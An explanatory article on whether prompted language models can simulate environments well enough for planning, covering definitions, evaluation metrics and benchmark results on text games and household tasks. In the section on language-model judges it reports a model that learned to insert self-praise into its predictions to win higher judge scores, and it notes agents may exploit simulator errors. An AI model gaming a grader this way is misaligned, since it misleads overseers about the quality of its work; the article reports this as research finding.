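# Can a prompted language model simulate an environment well enough to plan in it?

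## What it means for a language model to simulate an environment

A language model is a program that predicts which words are likely to come next in a text. Text can describe an action, such as a move in a game, a click on a web page or a command typed into a computer, so the model can also try to predict what the action will do. When someone describes a situation and an action and the model writes out the result, it is acting as a *simulator*. The most direct use of a simulator is planning, because a program that can predict the effects of its actions can compare several of them before taking any.

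For decades, engineers have built predictive models for planning, usually one environment at a time. The newer question is whether a general-purpose language model can simulate an environment well enough for planning from a written prompt, without training on that environment.

### Agents, states and transitions

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error. An *agent* is whatever chooses the actions. The *environment* is whatever those actions affect, such as a game, a web shop, a database or a computer. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introduction to the field, defines a *state* as a complete description of the world and an *observation* as a partial one. For planning, the state amounts to every fact that affects what happens next.

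An environment is *partially observable* when observations leave out part of its state, as they do in most interesting environments. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a simulated household where the text never mentions what is inside a closed drawer, although the contents determine what the agent finds when it opens the drawer. Observations can leave out much more than this. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent working in a company's digital workspace, where the state may include millions of files, as well as service settings and system logs, but the agent sees just a success message after updating a customer record.

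A *transition* is the change from one state to the next, and the *transition function* T is the rule behind it:

s' = T(s, a)

Here s is the current state, a is the action and s' is the next state. If the outcome is partly random, T gives a probability for each possible next state instead of a single answer. A transition can also include changes that the agent doesn't make directly. In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) give the example of a sink with a cup in it. The agent turns on the tap, which is an action-driven change, and the cup then fills with water, which is an environment-driven change. They split T into two functions, one for each kind of change, and apply them in that order so that they can test a model on each.

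A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it has seen so far. A language model can serve as either a policy or a simulator, so the two are easy to confuse. A policy takes a situation and produces an action, while a simulator takes a situation and an action and produces the next situation. The Qwen Team (2026) argue in *Qwen-AgentWorld* that research on language-model agents has dealt almost entirely with policies.

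Many papers call the simulator a "world model". In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) finds that term surprisingly ambiguous because people apply it to video generators, learned simulators, and systems that produce actions and forecasts together. "Simulator" is plainer, but some authors use it only for the real game engine.

### Ore and a depot

A base in a strategy game holds 120 ore and earns 10 more each second. The agent orders a depot, a building that costs 100 ore. To simulate the game, the model must work out how much ore the base holds 5 seconds later.

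The order takes the total down to 20, and five seconds of income add 50, so the answer is 70. The depot is now under construction and nothing else has changed. Here are that answer and three wrong ones:

| Predicted state after 5 seconds | Ore | Depot | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | under construction | as before |
| Copy of the starting state | 120 | none | as before |
| Income left out | 20 | under construction | as before |
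| Invented unit | 70 | under construction | one extra soldier |

The copied answer ignores both the order and the passage of time. But it is correct about every part of the game that didn't change, which is nearly all of it in a real match, so a careless accuracy measure can give it a high score. The answer of 20 gets the change caused by the action right but misses the one caused by the environment. The last answer gets the arithmetic right but includes a soldier who appears without any cause.

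Each mistake would mislead a planner differently. If the agent wants a 60-ore scout next, it can buy one with its 70 ore, but a forecast of 20 would make it wait unnecessarily. A forecast of 120 would suggest that it can afford a second depot, but the game would reject the order. The invented soldier might lead the agent to plan an attack with a unit that does not exist.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II*, report a real counterpart. Their agent, playing the strategy game StarCraft II, first proposed to build a supply depot, which raises the number of units a player can support. A 5-second forecast put the player's minerals at 50 and the depot at 23% complete, with 18 units' worth of supply still unused. The player had no need of more supply and was about to run short of money, so the agent trained a worker instead. (Their simulator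 had extra training on recorded games, so this case shows how a forecast can help and is no evidence about prompting alone.)

### Planning as a loop

Planning with a simulator repeats a short cycle:

1. Propose a few candidate actions.
2. Predict the outcome of each.
3. Score the predicted outcomes against the goal.
4. Take the best-scoring action in the real environment.
5. Observe what really happened, and start again.

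In step 4, the agent chooses the action a that maximises score(T̂(s, a)), where T̂ is the simulator's approximation of T. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present this loop as an algorithm for agents that use websites, in which a language model both predicts the outcomes and scores them.

Step 5 matters because each real observation replaces the forecast, so a mistake at one step need not carry over into the next. When the planner looks several steps ahead before acting, each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction, so mistakes can carry over. This chain of predictions is called a *rollout*, and the number of steps or seconds it covers is the planner's *horizon*.

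In this loop, the simulator only has to be accurate enough for the planner to rank the candidates correctly. An error about the colour of a wall is harmless if no score depends on it, but an error in a single number can reverse a decision. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based simulators, describes work on the mismatch between textual accuracy and usefulness for planning in a simulated web shop. A predicted page can match the real one almost word for word and yet omit the one product the agent is looking for, while a page in quite different words that keeps the product leads to the right action.

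### Why anyone would want this, and why it might fail

Wang and colleagues say that building a simulator by hand usually takes a team of experts weeks or months. An agent can instead try actions in the real environment, which works well in a game that restarts at the press of a key but often doesn't elsewhere. Gu and colleagues point out that a single shopping site offers many actions that are hard or impossible to undo, such as submitting an order or creating an account. Trying actions for real is also slow. On Gu and colleagues' benchmark sites, an agent that searched by clicking through real pages took roughly ten times as long per task as one that never looked ahead.

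Shared systems are also hard to plan in. If an agent explores two plans at once in a live database and one plan deletes a record, the record is gone for the other plan too. Li, Inan and colleagues start from this problem, since copying the system for each plan may take too many resources or break access rules. The Qwen Team also point to the difficulty of using proprietary software and systems with no public version to run.

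Zhu observes that a language model's training text is full of events, actions and their consequences, so learning to predict the next word may also teach the model something about how environments behave. This makes language models natural candidates for simulating environments. Gu and colleagues make the same case for websites.

The same training also gives reason for doubt. A model that predicts likely words will produce text that reads like a game report or a database reply, but that text may be false. As Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026) write in *GlobeBench*, "A response can look right and still carry the wrong numbers". They tested twenty models on predicting the responses of software, games and other environments, and the best model succeeded on just under half of the tasks.

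In the depot example, a simulator might attach the correct message, "Depot ordered", to any of the three wrong answers. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, found that models simulating software tools made this kind of error, giving the right feedback but updating the underlying records wrongly. An agent that reads only the feedback cannot detect the error.

Planning can make a simulator's errors more harmful. A planner picks the action with the best predicted outcome, so it tends to favour actions whose outcomes the simulator overrates. Saban and colleagues raise the same worry about training agents in simulators, since the agents may learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

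The survey by Li, Wang and colleagues also states that a prompted simulator can use only what the model already knows and what the prompt contains. If the game's makers raised the price of a depot from 100 last week, a model trained before then will keep using the old price until someone puts the new one in the prompt.

### What the prompt may contain

The simplest form of prompting is usually called *zero-shot*. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) set the standard definitions. In the zero-shot setting, the model receives a description of the task in ordinary language and no worked examples. In the *few-shot* setting, the prompt also includes worked examples, usually between 10 and 100 in the paper's tests. Both settings leave the model's weights unchanged, unlike *fine-tuning*, which adjusts them on a dataset for the task, typically thousands of examples or more.

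For a simulator, a worked example is a recorded transition, which consists of a state, an action and the state that actually followed. A zero-shot prompt may therefore include the rules of the game, the price of a depot and a full description of the current position, but no sample transitions. This still allows the prompt to give the model a lot of help. Liu and colleagues include the code of the tool the agent is calling, so in principle the model can work out the result by following the code line by line.

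Some experiments are hard to classify as zero-shot or few-shot. Wang and colleagues did not fine-tune their model, but each prompt included one or two example transitions from a game outside the test set, so their results are few-shot on a strict reading. Saban and colleagues describe their general-purpose models as zero-shot, but each prompt shows every earlier action and the environment's response to it. This history is included to establish the current state, but it consists of real transitions from the environment being simulated, so a model could also learn the rules from it.

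### State supplied or state inferred

What the prompt reveals about the current state matters more. In one set-up, used by Liu and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, every query includes the full, true state. The simulator is given "ore 120, income 10 per second" and only has to predict the transition.

In the other setup, the simulator sees the history and has to work out the state for itself. Suppose the log shows that the base started with 50 ore, gathered 10 a second for 17 seconds and then spent 100 on a barracks. The simulator must work out that 120 ore is left before it can apply the next action and get 70. If it answers 60, it could have made the mistake in reconstructing the state or in applying the action. Liu and colleagues say explicitly that they supply the state to test the single transition separately from the work of reconstructing what came before. In *GlobeBench* the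 model has only the history and the final action. The simplest method in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) also leaves the model to work out the state, putting the instructions, the whole history and the current action into a single call.

A history may also not be enough to determine the state. It can then support at best a *belief state*, which is a probability for each possible state given that history. Zhang and colleagues encounter this problem in StarCraft II, where the engine tracks everything on the map but a player sees only what is near friendly units. If an enemy army is waiting out of sight, even a perfect reasoner could not predict with certainty what the player will see in 5 seconds. Some of the error in such tests therefore comes from the environment and would remain even with a perfect model.

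Li, Inan and colleagues propose a middle option, in which the simulator starts without the full state but can look up facts in the real system through read-only queries. Choosing each query after seeing the last result helps when one fact points to the next, as when a customer record names an account, the account names a policy and the policy lists an exception. If each of three such links could lead to any of ten places, a simulator that follows the links needs only four reads, while one that has to choose all its reads in advance needs several hundred to be right most of the time. The queries return only the system's current state, so the simulator has to keep track of any changes made in the imagined plan itself.

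### The whole next state or only the changes

The output also comes in two main forms. A simulator can write out the entire next state, or it can list only the changes and leave a simple program to apply them to the old state. For the depot, the two changes are that ore goes from 120 to 70 and a depot under construction appears. Liu and colleagues use this form and mark each change as an addition, a modification or a deletion. In this form, the copied answer from the table becomes an empty list.

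A model that lists only what an action changes doesn't rewrite the rest of the state, so it can't miscopy it. A model that rewrites the full state can make an error in any line, including lines about objects the action didn't affect. But if a list omits a change, the old value stays in place and nothing marks it as wrong. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude in their survey that full states suit compact environments such as text games. Lists of changes suit web pages, which may run to thousands of words when a click alters only a few elements. Gu and colleagues instead ask the model for a short description in plain English of what the click would do. That is enough to score a candidate action, though Li, Wang and colleagues note that this format loses accuracy fastest as the horizon grows.

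Many simulators predict only the observation, which is all an agent would see. This can hide mistakes for a long time. On most computers, a command that successfully deletes a file prints nothing, so a simulator that returns a blank line is correct even if it fails to keep track of the deletion. That mistake can show up only when a later command lists the folder.

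## Measuring a simulator against the real environment

To test a simulator, researchers first run the real environment and record what each action did. They then give the model a recorded situation and action, ask it to predict the outcome, and compare its prediction with the recorded outcome.

The source of the recorded actions limits what a test can show. Liu and colleagues had a small language-model agent operate 191 software environments for up to 30 steps each, and saved the full state before and after every tool call. Such a log contains only the actions the agent chose, but a planner also needs predictions about actions it will reject. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using text games, where the engine can list every valid move. They followed a winning sequence in each of 31 games and recorded every valid action at most one step away from it, collecting 76,369 transitions.

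### Comparing text and comparing states

The simplest comparison is *exact match*, which counts a prediction as correct only if it equals the record character for character. Liu and colleagues apply it to the message that a tool returns and call the result *Feedback Match*. It is easy to compute and requires no judgment, but a prediction with the right content can fail because of its format. When a tool could not find a security, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted the right message, "Security not found", but scored zero because it left out the surrounding structure, which included a flag for success or failure. On tool calls that failed, the model's Feedback Match was 15%, although it correctly predicted every time that the state would stay the same.

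Counting shared words has the opposite fault. *MEMWM* (2026) illustrates this with a 22-word description of a kitchen where a clean mug stands on the countertop. If a simulator writes "dirty" instead of "clean", 21 of the 22 words still match, but an agent that needs a clean mug may waste its next steps washing one.

Comparing states avoids most of the trouble with wording. For Liu and colleagues' *Config Match*, applying the simulator's list of changes Δ̂ to the old state s must give exactly the recorded next state s':

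Config Match = 1 if Apply(s, Δ̂) = s', and 0 otherwise

One wrong field brings the score to zero, so Config Match can't separate a near miss from a wild guess. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *World Agent*, use a graded measure, the F1 score over changed fields. A predicted change counts only if it has both the right field and the right new value. Precision is the share of predicted changes that are correct, and recall is the share of real changes that the simulator found. F1 combines them:

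F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table applies these measures to the four depot forecasts, assuming a state with 20 fields, including one each for ore, the depot and the number of soldiers.

| Predicted state after 5 seconds | Config Match | Share of all fields correct | F1 on changed fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Copy of the starting state | 0 | 90% | 0 |
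| Income left out | 0 | 95% | 0.5 |
| Invented soldier | 0 | 95% | 0.8 |

The copy gets 90% of the fields right without predicting anything, but its F1 is zero.

Even a perfect reasoner would fail some state comparisons because some values exist only at run time. In one of Liu and colleagues' samples, a tool checks a one-time password and writes the current time into a record. Qwen3.5 identified all five fields that would change, but its time was 34 seconds off, so the prediction failed. Fields like this time appear in roughly a quarter of the models' failures on calls with three or more changes, but they don't explain all of those failures. On the password call, each of the other six models also got at least one other field wrong.

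*MEMWM* gives each kind of field its own comparison and weight, so a predicted price can earn partial credit for being close. But someone has to write the rules for each environment and decide which facts matter. For household and science tasks, a small language model extracts the facts from the text, and any mistake it makes affects the score.

### Using a language model as the judge

A page of search results has no short list of fields to compare, and two very different pages can both be reasonable predictions. For such cases, researchers often ask another language model to grade the answer. *Qwen-AgentWorld* does this in AgentWorldBench, a benchmark of 2,170 predictions in seven kinds of environment, from command lines to Android phones. The judge sees the real output next to the prediction and gives marks from 1 to 5 for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The final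 score is their average, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. How strictly the judge must compare depends on the content:

| Class of content | Examples | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | the result of a calculation, text that a command prints back | an exact match |
| Pre-existing | the version of a program installed before the session began | the right format and a plausible value |
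| Runtime metadata | timestamps, process numbers, memory addresses | the right format and a value in the valid range |

Under these rules, the 34-second error in the password record would not lower the simulator's score. But a simulator can also earn full marks when it guesses a plausible but wrong compiler version, even if the agent's next command works only with a particular version.

Averaging can hide mistakes too. A prediction that gets the lowest mark for factuality and perfect marks for everything else still averages 4.2 out of 5.

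The choice of judge affects scores more than rankings. The Qwen Team had three models grade the same predictions. GPT-5.2 was the strictest and Gemini 3 Flash the most lenient, so scores from different judges can't be compared. But all three ranked the simulators in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99.

A model can also learn to exploit the judge. When the Qwen Team used judge scores as a training reward, their model learned to add praise for its own work to its predictions, such as a remark that an operation had "completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The team responded by basing a tenth of the reward on programs that check correctness directly, among other measures.

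### When nothing changes

Wang and colleagues call a transition *static* if the state stays the same and *dynamic* if it changes. The label depends on which part of the transition they are testing. If the agent picks up an apple and nothing else happens, the action-driven step is dynamic and the environment-driven step that follows is static.

Combining static and dynamic transitions in one score can make a useless simulator look good. Suppose that 60 of 100 test transitions are static. The *copy baseline*, which always returns the current state unchanged, scores 60% without ever predicting a change. Now take two real simulators that both score 70%. The first gets all 60 static transitions and 10 of the 40 dynamic ones right, while the second gets 50 static and 20 dynamic ones right. The second correctly predicts twice as many changes as the first, despite having the same overall score.

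*RLVR-World* (2025) reports a simulator, trained on Wang and colleagues' text games, that correctly predicted 73.57% of static transitions, where the state stays the same, and 33.14% of dynamic ones, where it changes. Its overall score was 57.01%, which implies that about 59% of the test transitions were static. Copying the current state as the prediction every time would therefore have scored about 59%, slightly better than the trained simulator.

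Surazhsky, Elovici and Brafman (2026), in *Persistence Floors*, propose measuring how far a simulator gets from the copy baseline towards a perfect score. They call this *lift*:

lift = (score − copy score) / (perfect score − copy score)

In the example, a score of 70% gives a lift of (70 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 0.25. A simulator worse than copying has a negative lift. The evidence comes from simulators trained on images, where consecutive frames are nearly identical. On a scale where 1 is perfect, copying the last frame scored above 0.5 in 28 of 38 combinations of model, environment and scoring method. One of the researchers' own earlier models scored 0.979, while copying scored 0.996. Of 14 recent papers that reported a prediction score, 11 included nothing to compare it with.

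Lift alone can't distinguish the two simulators that score 70%, so a test still has to report static and dynamic accuracy separately. It should also keep the static transitions, because a simulator must predict when an action fails. Liu and colleagues include 100 static samples among their 400, and 20 of those are calls that return an error. A simulator that always returned an empty list of changes would therefore get a Config Match of 25%.

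### Starting from the truth or from the last prediction

A single-step test gives the simulator the real state before each prediction, so if it predicts 20 ore instead of 70, the error affects only that transition. In a free rollout, the simulator continues from its own prediction of 20 ore, and every later purchase it predicts may be wrong.

AgentWorldBench is a single-step test, but it gives the model the true history, whereas Wang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues give it the true state. It therefore matters which turn the model is asked to predict. For the text environments, the Qwen Team samples five turns from each recording: the first, which has no history, the last, which has the longest history, and three in between.

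A common way to score a simulator is to measure the share of its rollouts that are still entirely correct after k steps. *From Watching to Playing* (2026) calls this share S(k) and uses it to evaluate simulators of video games. On *Flappy Bird*, two ways of building a simulator gave the same S(1), but after five steps 44% of one simulator's rollouts were still correct, against 26% of the other's.

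*Grid-Bench* (2026) uses a format between these two. The model receives the true starting state and a list of events, and must predict the final state without seeing the intermediate states. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 95% of the time after one event and 13% after 64.

Chen and colleagues test their models with and without feedback. Without it, the simulator predicts successive stretches of time and never receives the true state, much like a planner looking several steps ahead. With feedback, the simulator receives the actual result of each action before it predicts again, which is closer to an agent that plans one step, acts and observes the result.

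### Fidelity and usefulness for decisions

A planner only needs a simulator to rank its candidate actions correctly, so an inaccurate simulator that gets the ranking right can be more useful than a nearly perfect one that gets it wrong. Suppose a raid will reach the base in 20 seconds. The base has 120 ore and earns 10 more each second. A turret and a depot cost 100 ore each, and the turret takes 15 seconds to build. The agent must have a finished turret when the raid arrives, and it wants to start the depot as early as it safely can. It can order either building now and the other once it has enough ore.

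In the real game, ordering the depot first delays the turret by 8 seconds, so the turret finishes after 23 seconds, which is too late. One simulator gets 12 of the 20 fields wrong in each forecast, including the workers' positions and the amount of ore left in the ground, but it predicts both buildings correctly. Another is nearly perfect, except that it predicts a 10-second build time for the turret.

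| | Turret ready if ordered first? | Turret ready if ordered second? | Fields correct | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real game | yes | no | | turret first |
| Sloppy simulator | yes | no | 16 of 40 | turret first |
| Nearly perfect simulator | yes | yes | 39 of 40 | depot first |

The agent with the nearly perfect simulator loses its base.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this idea exact. Many planning methods work out how good a state is by adding the immediate reward to the value of the state that follows. This calculation is a *Bellman update*. For a policy π and a function v that gives each state a value, it is:

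T_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S')]

Here A is an action the policy picks, r is the reward, S' is the next state according to the model, and γ is a discount on later rewards. E is the average over possible actions and next states. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they produce the same updates for every policy and value function in those sets. If v depends only on the turret and the depot, the sloppy simulator gives the same updates as the real game for the two plans above.

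As the sets of policies and value functions grow, fewer models are value-equivalent, until only the true one is left. A simulator built for one goal can therefore leave out much more than one that has to serve any goal. Grimm and colleagues also prove that training a model to make the recorded transitions as likely as possible, the usual method, can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available. Ranking actions requires even less accuracy, since a simulator that overrates every action by the same amount still puts them in the right order.

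Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) show in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that a model can predict well and still lead to poor control, a problem usually called objective mismatch. They took a small neural network that predicted the motion of a pole balanced on a cart, and adjusted its last layer so that the controller using those predictions did worse but the predictions were no less accurate. The controller's reward fell from 176 to 98, while the network's accuracy on recorded data rose slightly. Because they were looking for such a failure, the result shows that it can happen but is weak evidence of how often it does. They also compared 1,000 ordinary networks on the same task. Networks that predicted recordings of expert play more accurately tended to give better control, but this did not hold for accuracy on data from the whole range of possible states.

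A text simulator can help an agent plan even when many of its predictions are inexact. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator trained for household tasks. When an action revealed new objects, such as the contents of a cabinet, the simulator's prediction was exactly right only 26% of the time. Such predictions can still be useful, because a wrong guess about what is in a cabinet can be a sensible reason to open it. At each step the agent proposed four actions, and a second trained model, the critic, picked the one with the best predicted result. The agent succeeded 66.4% of the time with this method, compared with 56.9% when it took the action it had proposed most often and 70.4% when the true results replaced the simulator's predictions.

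Some tests try to measure this usefulness directly. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) tells its judge to ignore minor errors unless they would mislead the agent's next decision. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) gives a judge the prediction and two real web pages, one that followed the action and one that followed a different action from the same starting page. The judge has to pick the right page from the prediction alone. With predictions from a model trained to write out the whole next page, the judge was right 47.8% of the time, no better than guessing. The paper argues that the one relevant change can get lost in a long copy of everything that stayed the same. In *R-WoM* (2025), the simulator itself chooses between two real observations. Models were right more than 75% of the time, but choosing the right page is easier than producing it.

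It is possible to tell two outcomes apart without knowing which is better for the goal. The most direct test of a simulator is to let an agent plan with it and count the tasks the agent completes, but that count also depends on which actions the agent proposes and how well it scores them. Gao and colleagues' agent failed almost 30% of its tasks even when it could see the true result of every action it considered.

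## Single-step accuracy in text games and household tasks

Wang and colleagues describe their 2024 test as the first to measure how well a language model can act directly as a simulator. Their benchmark, ByteSized32-State-Prediction, contains 76,369 transitions recorded from 31 text games. Each game covers one idea from elementary science or everyday life, such as mixing paint, taking a photograph or running a bath at the right temperature. A typical state holds about ten objects. The test uses 2,954 of the transitions, with up to ten dynamic and ten static ones for each verb a player can use.

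The scores below are for a January 2024 version of GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

### GPT-4 on 31 text games

Every query gave GPT-4 the true current state and a description of the task. Queries also included the action, except those about changes the environment makes by itself. Some prompts also contained the game's rules, which explain what each action does, what each object property means and how objects change by themselves over time. People who had read the code and played the game wrote one set of rules, and GPT-4 wrote another from the code.

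The table shows GPT-4's accuracy, in percent, on dynamic transitions. In each cell, the first number is for writing out the whole next state and the second is for listing only the changes.

| Rules in the prompt | Changes caused by the action | Changes caused by the environment | Whole step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 77.1 / 68.4 | 38.6 / 22.2 | 59.9 / 51.6 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 76.1 / 75.2 | 44.1 / 49.7 | 59.0 / 59.5 |
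| None | 70.8 / 67.7 | 24.4 / 22.3 | 54.1 / 52.2 |

At best, GPT-4 correctly predicted the effect of an action 77.1% of the time, but it correctly predicted at most 49.7% of the changes that the environment makes by itself. On steps where something changed, its best score for predicting the whole step was 59.9%. That score can be higher than the environment score because it includes steps where only the action changed anything.

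When GPT-4 had to predict both kinds of change at once, it tended to predict only the action's direct effect. It missed other changes that it could predict when the prompt asked only about the environment. In the sink example, it would predict that the tap was on but the cup was still empty.

GPT-4 also did surprisingly badly on static steps, where nothing changes. When it wrote out the whole state, it predicted at most 63.5% of these steps entirely correctly, although copying the input would have scored 100%. Listing only the changes raised this to 73.9%. With rules written by people, that format lowered GPT-4's accuracy on dynamic steps by about eight points, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the more complicated output was the reason. With rules GPT-4 wrote itself, the format did not lower accuracy on dynamic steps.

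Rules helped most with predicting changes caused by the environment, where a model has the least information. When GPT-4 listed only those changes, its accuracy was 49.7% with rules it had written itself and 22.2% with human-written rules, the same as with no rules. Wang and colleagues nonetheless saw no obvious difference between the two sets of rules. GPT-4's rules are of limited use for building a simulator, because it wrote them from the game's code, and anyone who has the code can already run the game.

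A planner also needs to know whether an outcome is good. Given the true next state, GPT-4 correctly predicted the player's score and whether the game was over in 92.1% of cases with rules it had written itself, 81.8% with human-written rules and 61.5% with no rules.

### Temperatures, timers and light bulbs

Wang and colleagues sorted the errors by the property that should have changed. GPT-4 handled most simple yes/no properties well. It had trouble with numbers that need arithmetic, such as an object's temperature or how many time steps a food has spent above its safe temperature. It also made many errors on camera settings, such as aperture and focus.

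Yes/no properties can be hard to predict, however. One of the troublesome properties was whether a light bulb is on, which requires tracing a circuit. The difficulty seems to depend more on how much has to be worked out to get the new value than on the form the value takes. On this account, the ore in the depot example is a hard case because its value depends on both a price and the passage of time.

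Four of the researchers also did the task by hand, on the five games where GPT-4 had been worst at predicting the effects of actions. They scored 80%, against a reported 49% for GPT-4 (though the five scores they list for GPT-4 average 39%). The sampling largely determined GPT-4's score, since for each game the researchers tried to pick ten transitions that it had got right and ten that it had got wrong. The human score is more informative, because even if the four people got every one of GPT-4's successes right, they must also have solved about three fifths of its failures to reach 80%. In a game about clean energy, however, they scored only 50%.

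All of these results come from tasks that favour the models. Wang and colleagues note that actions like opening a container are common knowledge, so models are likely to do better on them than on specialised subjects such as medicine.

### Seven models on five environments

A wider test came from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Word to World*, first released in December 2025. They prompted seven models to predict the next response in five text environments:

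- ALFWorld, a simulated home where the agent finds, heats, cleans and moves objects
- SciWorld (also called ScienceWorld), a set of school science experiments in a building with several rooms
- TextWorld, a text adventure with locked doors, keys and a list of errands
- WebShop, a simulated online store
- StableToolBench, a collection of online tools that reply to requests for data

For the first four, the model was shown a real session up to some action and had to predict the environment's reply, along with a flag for whether the task was now complete. A prediction counted as correct only if both matched the record exactly. The prompts for ALFWorld and SciWorld also described the starting state, including what was inside closed cupboards, so a model could look up what an agent would find on opening one.

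Each cell below gives the percentage of exact matches, first zero-shot and then with three examples in the prompt.

| Model | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45 → 64 | 41 → 56 | 0 → 11 | 57 → 62 |
| GPT-4o | 44 → 57 | 46 → 49 | 8 → 14 | 58 → 65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 43 → 63 | 34 → 50 | 0 → 12 | 52 → 63 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44 → 63 | 36 → 52 | 0 → 13 | 58 → 64 |
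| GPT-5 | 35 → 67 | 13 → 49 | 9 → 44 | 46 → 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 → 62 | 45 → 61 | 4 → 40 | 58 → 66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65 → 77 | 57 → 73 | 18 → 49 | 59 → 57 |

Every model scored zero on StableToolBench, with or without examples, which is unsurprising because the replies contain facts that a model would have to have memorized. One sample request is for the identification codes of Japanese banks. The real tool returned a long list of them, while one of the paper's simulators returned invented banks with codes like 01234567.

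The WebShop scores may overstate how well a model simulates the store. In the paper's sample session, the agent clicks on a size and then a colour, and the store appears to return the same product page both times. A simulator that repeated the last page would get such steps right. Li and colleagues give one score per environment and do not separate steps that change the state from steps that don't, so we can't tell how much of the 46% to 66% comes from steps like these.

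Small models that the same researchers fine-tuned reached over 98% accuracy on both ALFWorld and SciWorld, so randomness in the environments explains little of the remaining error there.

### Why GPT-5 scored 13%

GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the test, scored only 13% on SciWorld without examples, less than a third of the score of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. With three examples, GPT-5 scored 49%.

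GPT-5 showed the same pattern on ALFWorld and WebShop. On ALFWorld, it had the lowest zero-shot score of the seven models and the second highest with three examples. On WebShop, it went from last to within a point of the top. Li and colleagues don't explain this. Three examples are too few to teach a model much about heat or electricity, but they are enough to show how long a reply should be, which stock phrases to use and how to mark the task as complete. A reply with the right text still scored nothing if its completion flag was wrong. Much of GPT-5's zero-shot error therefore probably came from replies in the wrong format.

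This can't be the whole explanation. Even with examples, GPT-5 got half of the SciWorld replies wrong and was still second from last. The examples also helped some models far more than others. GPT-4o gained only three points on SciWorld, so either it could already produce the format without examples or the examples did little to teach it.

The prompt itself may have caused some errors. Li and colleagues print one of their SciWorld starting descriptions, for a task that involves finding tin around the kitchen. Its entries for the kitchen, living room and sewer all repeat the description of the bathroom, with its bathtub and toilet. A model that relied on this prompt would wrongly predict a bathtub in the kitchen. One example can't show how common the fault was. The high scores of the fine-tuned models suggest that it did them little harm, but they could learn what a kitchen contains from 40,000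 training sessions.

### Wrong wording and wrong outcomes

Some exact-match failures would not matter to any planner. When the agent examined a wooden door in one TextWorld session, the game's response was "it is what it is, a wooden door", while the simulator predicted "The wooden door looks well-built." Li and colleagues therefore call exact match a lower bound on accuracy in TextWorld. The game's room descriptions also include jokes that nobody could predict word for word.

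Other actions fail because of how the command is phrased. In ALFWorld, if an agent standing by a bed tries "pick up pillow 1", the game returns "Nothing happens." The command that works is "take pillow 1 from bed 1". A simulator that relies on common sense will predict that the agent now holds the pillow, and a planner that uses this prediction will send the agent to the armchair without it. SciWorld has a similar response, "No known action matches that input." To predict either response, a model has to know which commands the program accepts, and it can't get that from common sense.

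Giving the simulator examples doesn't always prevent wrong predictions. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave their simulator similar past transitions to consult. When the agent tried to take a bottle of soap from a bin, the simulator had just been shown a successful pickup from a shelf and predicted another, but in the real game nothing happened.

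The same paper shows how much accuracy depends on what else is in the prompt. It reused Li and colleagues' ALFWorld and ScienceWorld sessions with three newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and two sizes of Gemma 4, but its zero-shot prompt contained only the goal, the current observation and the action, without the earlier replies or the starting description. Exact match fell to between 0.4% and 7.6%. These models are smaller than most of the seven above, so the prompt may not explain the whole drop. But when the smaller Gemma could look up similar transitions from earlier in the same session, along with rules drawn from its own mistakes, its score rose from 3.6% to 43.9% on ALFWorld and from 0.4% to 20.7% on ScienceWorld. Earlier replies supply the phrasing and reveal facts, such as what was on a shelf the agent has already visited.

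Word-level F1 between the zero-shot predictions and the real replies was only 34% to 38% on ALFWorld and 13% to 25% on ScienceWorld. Predictions that were off by a word or two would have shared most of their words with the real replies, so this suggests wrong or missing content as well as odd phrasing, though a correct but wordy prediction would also score low.

Another language model can judge more directly whether the predicted change is right, regardless of wording. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 1,200 transitions in each environment. Before any extra training, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, described the change correctly 45.8% of the time on ALFWorld and 36.7% on ScienceWorld. Some of its failures were probably unavoidable because they involved hidden facts, such as the contents of closed drawers.

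These figures come from different models and prompts, and no study graded the same predictions on both exact wording and whether the predicted change was correct, so the error can't be divided precisely between the two. But a small model graded on meaning scored far higher than comparable models given a bare prompt and graded on exact match, and it was still wrong more often than right. So unfamiliar wording accounts for a large part of the zero-shot error, but small models, at least, also often predict the wrong change.

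### Newer models and complete rules

In *Looped World Models*, Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested some newer models on ScienceWorld as baselines for their own simulator. They scored predictions after feeding in five actions in a row, which is harder than predicting a single step. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the record exactly 47.2% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 30.8% and Qwen 3.5 Flash 10.0%.

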